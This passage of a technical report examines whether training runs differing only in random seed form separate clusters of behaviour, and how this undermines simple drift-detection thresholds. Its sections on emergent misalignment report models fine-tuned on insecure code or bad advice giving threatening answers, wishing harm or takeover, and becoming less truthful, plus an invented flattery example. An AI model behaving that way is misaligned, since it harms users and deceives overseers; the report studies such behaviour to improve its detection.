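The test is weak when there are few runs. With n runs, the dip is never below 1/(2n), and *diptest issues*, a set of notes on the software, explains that small samples often have exactly this minimum. Three runs always have a dip of 1/6, whatever their scores, because some single-peaked curve always fits three points as closely as this minimum allows. The test would therefore have been useless for the three Greek models, even though one scored far below the other two. It also cannot detect a cluster of one run, like the one on CoLA, because one distant run could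 belong to the tail of a single peak.

Small clusters take many more runs to detect. The dip of a uniform sample shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, while the dip from two tight groups depends only on their shares. If the smaller cluster's share is halved, the test needs about four times as many runs to reach the same p-value. A high p-value after ten runs is therefore very weak evidence that a recipe has no rare second outcome.

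### Peaks that come from the scoring

Another objection is that the scoring itself can create the two groups. Zhao and colleagues first counted a sum as correct only if every digit was right. If a model's errors on the 40 digits are independent, small differences per digit become large differences in the score:

| Error rate per digit | Sums with all 40 digits right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0% |
| 10% | 1% |
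| 3% | 30% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 0.3% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 96% |

Six runs with steadily decreasing error rates thus produce scores that bunch up at both ends. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that many emergent capabilities are a mirage that disappears under a continuous measure.

In reply, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous error score:

error = average over all sums x of [ max over digits i of L(x, i) ]

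Here L(x, i) is the loss on digit i of sum x, which is high if the model gave the correct digit a low probability. Like exact matching, the score depends on the worst digit of each sum, but it has no sharp cut-off. The addition runs still formed two groups. The Qwen models with 10% exam questions also did when the researchers measured their loss on MMLU (dip test p < 0.001). The dip test was also significant for the loss on question formation.

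This answers the objection about cut-offs, but even a continuous score can create or remove peaks by stretching one part of the scale and compressing another. An empty gap between two groups is stronger evidence that they are separate, because a continuous rescaling that keeps the runs in order can narrow the gap but can't move runs into it. The evidence was weaker on the counting task. In the clearest case, about 25% of runs failed, and they formed only a wide bump above a long tail on the continuous score.

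A cut-off can also hide groups. With 5% exam questions, nearly all the Qwen models had an accuracy close to 0%, but their losses on MMLU formed several clusters. The distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds had one smooth peak, so a developer who monitored only training loss would have missed the clusters.

### Runs that do not settle

Some runs belong to no cluster because their behaviour keeps changing. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained 50 seeds on question formation for each of several training sets and saved the models every 2,000 steps. All the runs got the in-distribution questions right, but on the diagnostic set the accuracy of some runs swung up and down during training. Qin and colleagues measured the swings with total variation, the average change in accuracy from one saved model to the next:

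TV = (1/|T|) · Σ |Acc(t) − Acc(t−1)|

The sum is over the saved models t, and |T| is the number of them. A run that stays at 0% or 100% has a total variation of zero, while one that alternates between 40% and 60% has a total variation of 20 points.

On five mixtures of training sentences, every stable run ended at 0% or 100%. Unstable runs tended to end in between, and Qin and colleagues point out that the final scores are clearly bimodal only when these runs are excluded. Excluding them makes sense when studying which rules a model can settle on, but a developer can't exclude the run that produced the model in use. If that run was unstable, stopping training 2,000 steps earlier might have given a model that behaves quite differently on unfamiliar sentences.

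The training data strongly affected which runs settled. None of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when the repeated statements had no clauses in the middle. Among training sets that did favour the hierarchical rule, stability depended on the number of distinct sentence structures in the statements. With fewer than 5, runs were stable because the models memorised the structures without learning a general rule. Runs were unstable with 5 to 20 structures and reliably settled on the hierarchical rule with 50 or more.

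### Bracket classifiers and their attention heads

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found groups in a different task and tried to predict a model's group from its internal activity. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like "(())". Every invalid string met neither condition, so a model could label the training strings correctly by either counting the brackets or checking the nesting. The diagnostic strings, such as "())(", have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

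The 270 models had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and different amounts of weight decay, which keeps weights small. Each combination had 15 runs. Some of the grouping reflects these settings, since 61 of the 66 models that always followed the counting rule had a single layer.

The 30 single-layer models without weight decay are better evidence that the seed can determine the outcome. They include models with both numbers of heads, but the number of heads had no significant effect on the scores. Of the 30, 18 judged the diagnostic strings by the first bracket alone, and the others mostly counted brackets. None of the 18 used this shortcut on ordinary strings, where it would have mislabelled half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that weight decay normally removes it. A developer who inferred the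 rule from a model's answers on ordinary strings would have been wrong about how all 18 judged the diagnostic strings.

Deeper models fit the idea of separate rules less well. The three-layer models' scores varied enormously, and only three of the 270 models followed the nesting rule without exception. Li and colleagues describe rule-following as categorical, but in the deeper models it looks more like a matter of degree.

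To predict which rule a model followed, they looked for attention heads that respond to nesting. Some heads consistently gave either more or less attention to positions where the closing brackets up to that point, counted from the left, outnumbered the opening ones. This pattern was visible on ordinary strings. Among the models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the diagnostic strings, as the nesting rule requires. However, 32% of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

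A similar head was less informative in 79 question-formation models that differed essentially only in the seed. It appeared in 59 of them, and 76% of those 59 mostly followed the hierarchical rule, compared with about 67% of all 79 models (about 53, inferred from the paper's figures). The absence of the head is more informative, since only about 8 of the 20 models without it (40%) mostly followed the rule.

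The heads are signs of a rule but not necessarily its cause. In the question-formation models, disabling them had almost no effect on the answers. In bracket models with one common type of head, disabling all attention patterns even strengthened the nesting rule. Using the heads to identify a new model's rule requires earlier runs whose rules are known and some idea of which rules to look for.

### Smooth variation

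On ordinary test data, the differences between runs are usually small and smooth. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2024) trained an image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run was 1.4 points better than the worst. Most of this variation was luck with the particular test images. When Jordan split the test set in half, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half averaged only 0.02 points above the mean of all runs on the other half.

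The explanation is that errors on different images are almost independent across runs. For example, 36.2% of the runs recognised one image and 60.7% recognised another. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of runs would have recognised both, and 21.83% did. With independent errors, the variance of the error rate on n test images is

(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where εᵢ is the proportion of runs that get image i wrong. Jordan subtracted this from the measured variance to estimate how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images. The standard deviation fell from 0.149 to 0.033 points.

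A sum of many independent successes and failures has a bell-shaped distribution with one peak. For two peaks, a run's errors must be correlated, as they are when one rule decides the answer to every item. A six-layer model that gets one diagnostic question wrong by following the linear rule gets nearly all of them wrong. Adding test items reduces the variation in accuracy between runs when errors are independent, but if a proportion s of runs gets every item right and the rest get every item wrong, the variance is s(1 − s) however long the test is.

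Unfamiliar data can increase the variation between runs without producing separate groups. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated that the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. The variance was about 58 times larger on sketches, but the spread was still small, and Jordan does not report separate groups. Runs that did well on sketches were no better than the others on ObjectNet, another collection of unfamiliar images, so some runs were not generally better than others at handling new data.

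A wide spread can also occur on in-distribution data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. After the correction for luck with the test items, the standard deviation across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Jordan calls the larger model's fine-tuning unstable but does not speculate about why.

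For language models more generally, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared next-word predictions. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with five pretraining seeds each. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) ),

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models give to the next word or word piece s. It is zero if the predictions are identical.

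The models' predictions first became more alike, as all the models learned how common each word is. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, when the models started to use context, their predictions diverged sharply. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The loss kept falling throughout, so the models were improving even while their predictions diverged. Fehlauer and colleagues found the largest differences on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

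Averages over pairs of models, like these, cannot show whether the models form groups. Suppose three of five models are identical, the other two are identical, and the distance between the two groups is 1. Six of the ten pairs are then at distance 1 and four are at distance 0, so the average is 0.6. Five models that are all 0.6 apart have the same average without forming groups.

Social biases are closer to the dispositions that matter for drift. Zhao and colleagues cite the MultiBERT models as a case where associative biases, such as linking an occupation with one gender, vary far more between seeds than in-distribution loss does. Bias scores that vary this widely may have one peak or several, and finding out which requires looking at the distribution of scores across individual models.

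### Conditions that favour separate groups

Runs formed the clearest groups when the training data fitted two rules that give opposite answers to a whole class of new items. The BERT runs on MNLI met this condition only partly, because no run consistently followed or avoided the shortcut. Their clusters overlap in HANS scores.

Limited capacity or limited data can also split the runs. In the addition task, models below a minimum size all failed, and somewhat larger ones succeeded or failed depending on the seed. For Qwen, either a larger model or more exam questions removed the split. In question formation, however, the six-layer models split and the three-layer models did not. This is probably because training directly rewarded the Qwen models for answering in the right format, whereas no training question rewarded one grammatical rule over the other. Extra capacity then helps a model apply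 a rule consistently but doesn't ensure that every run learns the same rule.

Whether outcomes form separate groups or vary smoothly also depends on whether a model can learn a skill partially. A model that has not learned the answer format fails nearly every exam question. Recognising photographs, by contrast, depends on many separate pieces of knowledge, and each run misses a slightly different set.

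Most of this evidence comes from small models on artificial tasks, so the conditions are more useful for suggesting where groups might occur than for predicting them. A developer can check the first condition before retraining by looking for dispositions that the fine-tuning examples fail to distinguish. For instance, if the users in the examples are always right and the model always agrees with them, the examples fit both a model that cares about accuracy and one that agrees with everybody.

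## Evidence from current language models and from misaligned behaviour

Most of the clear groups of training runs found so far came from small models that learned a grammar rule or classified strings of brackets. Developers worried about drift want to know whether larger language models also form groups, including in traits such as a readiness to harm people. Recent work only partly answers this. Researchers who interpolated linearly between the weights of models trained with the same recipe found little or no barrier. Other experiments repeated the kind of fine-tuning that makes models misaligned, but with only two runs per model, which is too few to tell whether the outcomes form groups.

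### Shift adapters from different seeds

Developers often fine-tune a large model without changing its original weights. A widely used method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps each weight matrix fixed and adds a trained update to it, the product of two much narrower matrices. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the update may consist of about 9 million numbers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained something even simpler, a shift adapter, which has a single vector for each layer. If h(x) is the model's internal activity after a layer on input x, the adapted model continues with

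h(x) + b,

where b is the trained vector for that layer and is the same for every input. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, all these vectors together contain only about 40,000 numbers. Across 17 tasks and 18 language models, shift adapters raised average accuracy from 0.620 to 0.746, and LoRA raised it to 0.745.

The researchers also trained shift adapters for nine behaviours, such as answering in French, talking like a pirate or copying the input, with three seeds each. They scored the model at five points on the straight line between two adapters for the same behaviour. In the median case, the model kept 99% of the adapters' improvement at the lowest-scoring point. As a control, they moved from a trained adapter towards a random vector of the same size. For behaviours that follow a fixed rule, such as copying, the model kept none of the improvement at the lowest-scoring point on these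 lines. The behaviour therefore survives the change from one seed to another, though not every change of this size.

A median can hide a small cluster. If 12% of runs belonged to a separate cluster, as with BERT on MNLI, only about 21% of pairs would join runs from different clusters (2 × 0.12 × 0.88). The median would look the same even if all of those pairs had high barriers. But Gröger and colleagues also give averages for the lines they scored twice, and the average dip was no larger than about 0.02 in any model. Adapters for such traits score around 0.45, so barriers can't have been both common and high.

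The cosine similarity between adapters from different seeds, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.91 in one model to 0.13 in another. The adapters were connected even when they were nearly perpendicular.

For OLMo-2-7B, the researchers also scored whole planes, each passing through three adapters trained for the same behaviour, which is a stricter test than checking pairs. For adapters trained on an early checkpoint (449 billion tokens), the behaviour stayed above half its peak on 13% of the plane. This share rose to 40% for the finished base model and about 80% after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Runs that start from a finished chat model may therefore be able to differ more before a barrier appears between them.

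It is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary fine-tuning. A shift adapter leaves all the model's calculations in place, so runs with different seeds are unlikely to reach incompatible solutions. The results may still apply to LoRA, which seems to work in a similar way. When Gröger and colleagues replaced a LoRA update with its average effect over many inputs, the model kept about 85% of the improvement. That fell to 74% when the training data taught an arbitrary code or lookup table that the original model could not have known.

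The choice of behaviours is a bigger limitation. Examples of answers in French leave little doubt about what the model should learn, whereas the BERT clusters appeared because the training data fitted more than one rule. The experiment found no clusters for behaviours that the examples specify clearly, but it did not test the same runs in cases where the examples fit more than one rule.

### Connected runs that answer differently

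*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) fine-tuned the model's own weights and did include a test of this kind. The model, Laya, has 421 million weights. It reads a text and a multiple-choice question and picks an option, but never writes text. The paper fine-tuned Laya four times, with different seeds, on the same 2,818 synthetic examples.

On the line between two of these runs, accuracy fell from 92.6% at both ends to 91.9% at the lowest of nine points measured in between. This barrier of 0.7 points (95% interval 0.1 to 1.5) is about five of the 743 test questions. The lowest of nine noisy measurements would usually fall below the average even if accuracy were constant. The two runs count as connected under the 2% tolerance that Frankle and colleagues used. For two runs of another recipe, which added examples with altered option names, the barrier was 0.1 points and the interval included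 zero.

The two ends of the first line nevertheless gave different answers to 8.3% of a larger set of 1,065 questions. The model halfway between them disagreed with one end on 4.2% and with the other on 4.7%. These figures add up to only slightly more than 8.3%, so the halfway model's answer matched neither end's on at most about 0.6% of questions. Along the line, one run's answers gradually replace the other's, while accuracy hardly changes.

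One of the tests works as a diagnostic set. Each answer option in Laya's questions has a name and a written description, and the test attaches the names to the wrong descriptions, so a model that relies on the names chooses wrongly. Three runs of the plain recipe scored about 33% (inferred from the paper's other figures), 37.1% and 44.8%. The only line measured runs between the first two, so it is not known whether the third is connected to them. Three runs are too few to show clusters, but a spread of about 12 points is large for a recipe whose four runs averaged 92.1% on ordinary questions, with a best score of 92.6%.

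The distance between the weights did not distinguish the recipes. Adding the examples with altered names raised accuracy on the swapped-name test to 82.3%, but this run was only 1.08 times as far from the plain run as two plain runs typically are from each other. Khan and colleagues estimate that only about 3% of the squared length of such a change comes from the new recipe and the rest from seed noise. A developer checking for drift by measuring distance would have seen nothing unusual, although the model had learned to go by the descriptions.

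### Barriers between adapters trained on different data

Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, found barriers between current language models trained on different data. They used three models with 8 to 9 billion weights and trained separate LoRA adapters on 5,000 examples in English and 5,000 in another language. They then tested the models along the line between the two adapters, using questions in the other language. Scores along the line were mostly flat for natural language inference and for questions about a text, but not for mathematics.

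The mathematics result rests on four of 27 combinations of model and language, because Lee and colleagues excluded the 23 in which training on the language made the model worse. In two of the four, Llama on Bengali and Qwen on Thai, accuracy dipped between two adapters of similar quality. In the other two, Qwen on Bengali and Swahili, it rose steadily from the English adapter to the target-language adapter. Lee and colleagues count these as disconnected too, because their definition of connectivity also requires the English adapter to do as well as the target-language one. A steady rise is not by itself a barrier, so the evidence for separate basins comes mainly from the first two cases.

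Since the adapters differ in their training language, the dips do not show that one recipe has several outcomes. Testing that would require two English mathematics adapters trained with different seeds. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the dip comes from the language and how much a new seed would have produced anyway. The two English adapters might not be connected either, since Kwok and colleagues found barriers between OLMo-1B runs trained on the same mathematics problems in the same order. Similarly, a developer who finds a barrier between an old model and its successor cannot tell how much of it comes from changes to the training without comparing runs that differ only in seed.

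### Another meaning of "basin"

The word "basin" also appears in work that does not compare training runs. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use it for a region around a single model in which random changes to the weights leave its benchmark scores unchanged. They added αδ to the weights, where δ is a random direction and α sets the step size, and repeated tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores stayed the same up to a certain step size, beyond which the model rapidly lost its abilities. Larger models tolerated larger changes.

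Such a basin has a sharp edge only when each answer is scored as right or wrong; the landscape is smooth on measures based on the answers' probabilities. Chen and colleagues argue that this scoring does not fully explain the flat region, because the wording of the answers often changes inside it while the final answer stays correct.

A wide basin in this sense does not imply that two seeds are connected, because the line between two trained models is not a random direction. Chen and colleagues found that a small step in the worst direction ruined every ability they tested. Along the direction in which ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples had moved the model, safety collapsed quickly, while scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding held up. A successor could therefore keep its predecessor's abilities but lose its safety training, and a test that perturbs the weights at random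 would give no warning.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a broad worsening of a model's behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code then included wishes to harm people or take over the world.

Models trained on insecure code are a promising place to look for clusters in behaviour. The training examples fit at least two rules, to write insecure code and to do harm in general, and these rules lead to opposite answers on a large class of new questions. In the grammar experiments, runs split most clearly under these conditions.

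However, a misaligned model follows the broad rule only some of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found that 7.5% of its answers to the eight original questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after fine-tuning on secure code. If runs do fall into two groups, the groups will probably differ in how often the models give harmful answers, as the BERT clusters differed in how often the shortcut led to wrong answers. Small differences in that rate are much harder to see than a split between 0% and 100%.

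### Two seeds for each model

Schreiber and Goldstein then tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two seeds for all but one model. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times. For example, after "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", one model continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. Another language model scored each completion from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned. The table gives the average score after secure code minus the average after insecure code, so a positive number means the insecure code did more damage. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

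| Model | Weights (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
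| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 | no data |

Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment consistent if the difference is positive and significant with both seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B meet this standard. In three more models, the difference is positive and significant with just one seed, which could suggest that only some runs of a recipe become misaligned.

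The numbers behind the labels do not support this reading. The first Llama-3.1-70B run narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The two seeds of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is labelled consistent, differ by 1.36 points, more than the seeds of any of the three inconsistent models. The inconsistent models have moderate effects that fall on either side of the significance cut-off, as one would expect from ordinary variation between runs.

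Some of the gaps between seeds may come from chance in the sampled completions rather than from the seed. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values (0.205 and 0.010) imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9 points. The gap of 0.95 points between its seeds has a standard error of about 1.4, so chance could easily account for it. Each figure in the table also compares two fine-tuned models, and the seed can affect both.

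In all five models with a significant positive effect, the second seed gave the larger value. If the seeds had no common influence across models, the chance of the same seed giving the larger value in all five would be 1 in 16, so this may well be a coincidence. Or the second seed may have put the training examples in the same order for every model, and that order may encourage misalignment.

Two runs can't show whether outcomes form clusters, because any two results could come from either a single spread or two clusters. Even when both runs of a model became misaligned, a minority of further runs might stay aligned. If 80% of a recipe's runs became misaligned, two seeds would both become misaligned 64% of the time.

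### When each run becomes misaligned

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during training and identified the last one at which the insecure version was not significantly worse than the secure one. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 of about 40 with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. At step 24, Qwen3-235B therefore passed the test with one seed and failed it with the other, although both runs failed by the end of training.

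If every run goes through the same change at a slightly different time, an experimenter who tests them at a fixed step can find two groups that would merge with more training. The experimenter should therefore check whether the groups persist at later steps, as Juneja and colleagues did for their BERT runs.

Results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, come closer to a difference in kind. In most affected runs, the model first learned to write insecure code and became less truthful later. In two runs, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the coding task. Both belong to models whose other run followed the usual order:

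| Model | Seed | Last step without a significant loss of truthfulness | Coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | first | 20 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | second | 3 | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | first | 12 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | second | 32 | 93.2% |

A developer can avoid the loss of truthfulness by stopping training early only if the model learns the task first. Schreiber and Goldstein describe the two patterns as ends of a spectrum, but two runs per model are too few to tell whether any runs fall between them, so more seeds would help more here than with any of their other results.

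After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned on the same set of unfinished sentences. Dangerous medical advice is much more closely related to questions about harm than insecure code is, so the examples leave less room for a model to learn a narrow rule. This fits the idea that training runs are more likely to reach separate outcomes when the training data do not determine which rule a model learns.

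### The search for a less misaligned solution

Another approach is to try to push training into a different outcome. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several step-size schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised the step size during training, which could in principle move a run from one basin to another.

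They generally found that models became more misaligned as the training loss fell. A run that had a lower loss than another and was nevertheless better aligned would be a sign of a different solution. To search for such runs, they computed

max over runs A and B of { score(A) − score(B) }, where loss(A) < loss(B) and score(A) > score(B).

Here the score measures alignment on questions outside finance. The largest difference was small, and it shrank as the researchers scored more answers, which suggests much of it was sampling noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the schedules produced no meaningful alternative.

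This is evidence against clusters that differ in alignment, at least for one model and one dataset. The researchers say the runs may have reached different minima that all produce misalignment, so the result is not evidence that all the runs share a basin. The experiment also varied the recipe as well as the seed, and a small set of schedules could have missed a rare outcome. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite, gives one reason to expect a single outcome. It found that training reaches general misalignment much more easily than misalignment confined to the training topic.

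### Attention heads in three misaligned models

If misaligned runs can work in several different ways, they might use different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA, each on a different kind of bad advice (medical, financial or about extreme sports), and looked for the parts responsible for the misalignment. They measured how the model's internal activity differs between misaligned and aligned answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model, and ranked the heads by how far each pushed the activity in the misaligned direction.

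Three heads were among the top five in all three models, out of 368 candidates. Chance would almost never produce such an overlap. To test whether the heads cause misaligned answers, Haseeb and Tahir gave each model's top five heads the outputs they would have had in the original model:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers before | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
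|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but the top five heads did better than all ten random sets in every model. Swapping the three shared heads' outputs between the fine-tuned models also partly preserved their preference for misaligned answers. So the models seem to share some of their mechanism even though they trained on different topics. The medical model still gave misaligned answers 22.9% of the time, so these heads don't explain all of its misalignment.

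Runs that differ only in the seed have more in common than these three, so they would plausibly use the same heads too. Haseeb and Tahir did not test this, since they trained one model per topic. Their method also starts from models that are already misaligned, so it could not have detected a second cluster of runs that learn the bad advice but otherwise behave normally. The starting checkpoint may also matter, as it did when Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints of OLMo3 on insecure code.

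## Why one threshold on the average difference fails

Few developers can retrain a model often enough to draw a histogram of its scores. With a handful of runs, they usually reduce the results to a mean and a standard deviation and apply a simple rule:

1. Retrain the old model several times with an unchanged recipe.
2. Score every run on the same test and compute the mean m and the standard deviation s.
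3. Score the successor on that test and flag it for drift if its score is more than 2s away from m.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 95% of unchanged runs stay within these limits, so false alarms are rare. Ginjala and colleagues used the equivalent threshold for comparing two single runs, which is 2.77 standard deviations.

*Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports a noise floor of this kind. Five small language models that differed only in their random starting weights had a mean perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 13.85, with a standard deviation of 0.046. The paper recommends 13.85 ± 0.05 as the noise range for any future comparison. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* uses the standard deviation to measure how much cognitive biases vary across three retrained models. It also takes a majority vote on the direction of each bias, which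 discards a result that appears in only one of the three runs.

For most published models, outsiders can't apply even this rule. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) surveyed the model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, of 300 fine-tuned language models. Only three cards reported results from more than one training run.

### A limit based on eight null models

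Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, needed such a limit to detect hidden traits. They fine-tuned language models to have a trait, such as a favourite animal, and asked them to continue lists without words, such as lists of three-digit numbers. Earlier research had shown that such lists can pass the trait to another model trained on them. To find traces of the trait, they counted how often each character appeared at each position in a list item and compared these rates with a neutral model's.

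With enough samples, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so they also required a difference to exceed a limit. They set it at twice the median of the largest difference among eight null models, which they fine-tuned the same way but without the trait examples. For lists of numbers from Qwen3-4B, the limit was 4.16 percentage points. In another version of the experiment, a written instruction gave the model its trait, so every model in the comparison had the same weights. The limit, now based on ten neutral instructions, was only 0.50 points. Across six list formats and two models, the limits for fine-tuned models were 2 to 16 times higher than those for instructed ones, because each fine-tuned model came from a separate training run.

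Tests for drift often leave out the variation between training runs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checks a test of alignment traits by having the same model answer every question twice. The test can reliably detect drift of at least 2.8 standard errors, which is about 3 percentage points in the best case. Those standard errors include noise from the choice of questions and the randomness in the answers, but not from differences between training runs.

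Kim and Choi also tested their limit on null models that they had not used to set it, and got one false alarm in 24 runs. That is a good rate overall, but there were only two runs for each combination of the two models and six formats. Two runs would miss a cluster with a 12% share more than three-quarters of the time.

### The variance of two clusters

Suppose that a proportion p of a recipe's runs falls in a smaller cluster and the rest in a larger one. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the larger cluster, μ₂ and σ₂ those of the smaller, and d = μ₂ − μ₁ the gap between the means. The mean of all runs is

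m = (1 − p)·μ₁ + p·μ₂ = μ₁ + p·d.

The larger cluster's mean is therefore p·d away from m, and the smaller cluster's mean is (1 − p)·d away. Within each cluster, the average squared distance of a run from m is the cluster's own variance plus the squared distance between the cluster's mean and m. Weighting the two clusters by their shares gives the variance of all runs:

(1 − p)·(σ₁² + p²d²) + p·(σ₂² + (1 − p)²d²).

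The terms that contain d² add up to p(1 − p)·d²·[p + (1 − p)], and the square bracket equals 1. So

variance = (1 − p)·σ₁² + p·σ₂² + p(1 − p)·d².

The first two terms sum to the average variance within the clusters. The third depends only on the shares and the gap. More calibration runs make the estimate of the third term more precise but do not make the term smaller.

An invented example shows how large the third term can be. Imagine that a developer measures how often a model flatters its users. In 88% of the runs of an unchanged recipe, the model flatters in about 5% of its answers, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. In the other 12%, it flatters in about 40% of its answers, with a standard deviation of 2 points. (The shares are those of the two BERT clusters on MNLI.) Then:

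mean = 0.88·5 + 0.12·40 = 9.2

variance = 0.88·1² + 0.12·2² + 0.12·0.88·35² = 0.88 + 0.48 + 129.36 = 130.72

The standard deviation is the square root of 130.72, about 11.4, and the gap between the clusters accounts for 99% of the variance. The upper limit is 9.2 + 2·11.4, or about 32%.

### Passing the wrong model

Suppose the successor flatters in 20% of its answers. That is 15 standard deviations above the larger cluster's mean and 10 below the smaller cluster's, so no run of the old recipe would plausibly have produced it. It still passes, because 20% is below 32%. If the developer retrains with the old recipe and gets a run from the smaller cluster, that run scores about 40% and fails, although the recipe has not changed.

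The rule flags about 12% of unchanged runs in this example, whereas only about 2% of a normal distribution lies above the upper limit. The lower limit is −14%, so the rule could not detect a successor that had stopped flattering altogether.

Changing the multiple of the standard deviation does not help, because unchanged runs score in two separate ranges, and any single range that covers both also covers the gap between them. With three standard deviations, the upper limit rises to about 43%, so nearly all unchanged runs pass, but so does a successor at 20%, 30% or 35%. A limit below 20% would catch the successor at 20%, but it would also fail every unchanged run from the smaller cluster.

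Choi and colleagues found a real recipe with this problem. They fine-tuned nine pretrained models to detect made-up answers to questions, using training sets of four sizes and 59 runs for each of the 36 combinations. The seed also selected each run's training examples from a larger pool. When they trained RoBERTa-large on 2,000 examples, most runs had an accuracy of about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 fell below 0.70, several of them close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. The mean accuracy was 0.884, although almost no run had that accuracy.

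The variance formula gives rough limits for this recipe. If the successful runs average 0.97, the 12 failures must average about 0.55 to bring the overall mean down to 0.884. The gap is then 0.42 and the standard deviation about 0.17, so the lower limit is about 0.54. A retrained detector with an accuracy of 0.60 is nearly useless, but it would pass as normal variation. The upper limit is above 1, which no detector can reach.

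A large standard deviation does less harm in approving a recipe than in detecting drift. One rule that Choi and colleagues tested approves a recipe if the mean minus two standard deviations is at least 0.70. A separate group of failures raises the standard deviation, which makes this rule stricter but makes a test for drift more lenient. Applied to 29 runs per recipe, the rule rarely approved a recipe that then failed in more than 10% of the remaining runs.

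### Calibration runs that miss the smaller cluster

A limit of 32% assumes that the developer knows the true mean and standard deviation. With a few calibration runs, the limit depends heavily on how many of them happen to fall in the smaller cluster. For five runs of the invented recipe, the typical results are as follows:

| Runs from the smaller cluster | Probability | Upper limit | Successor at 20% | Unchanged run at 40% |
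|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 53% | 7% | flagged | flagged |
| 1 of 5 | 36% | 43% | passes | passes |
| 2 of 5 | 10% | 57% | passes | passes |

In the most likely case (probability 0.88⁵, or about 0.53), all five of the developer's runs fall in the larger cluster. Their scores are all close to 5%, and the limit is near 7%. The successor at 20% correctly fails, but every later run from the smaller cluster fails too, and the developer will look for a cause in the new data or procedure when only the seed caused the difference. If one of the five runs falls in the smaller cluster, the limit rises to about 43%, and the test detects almost nothing.

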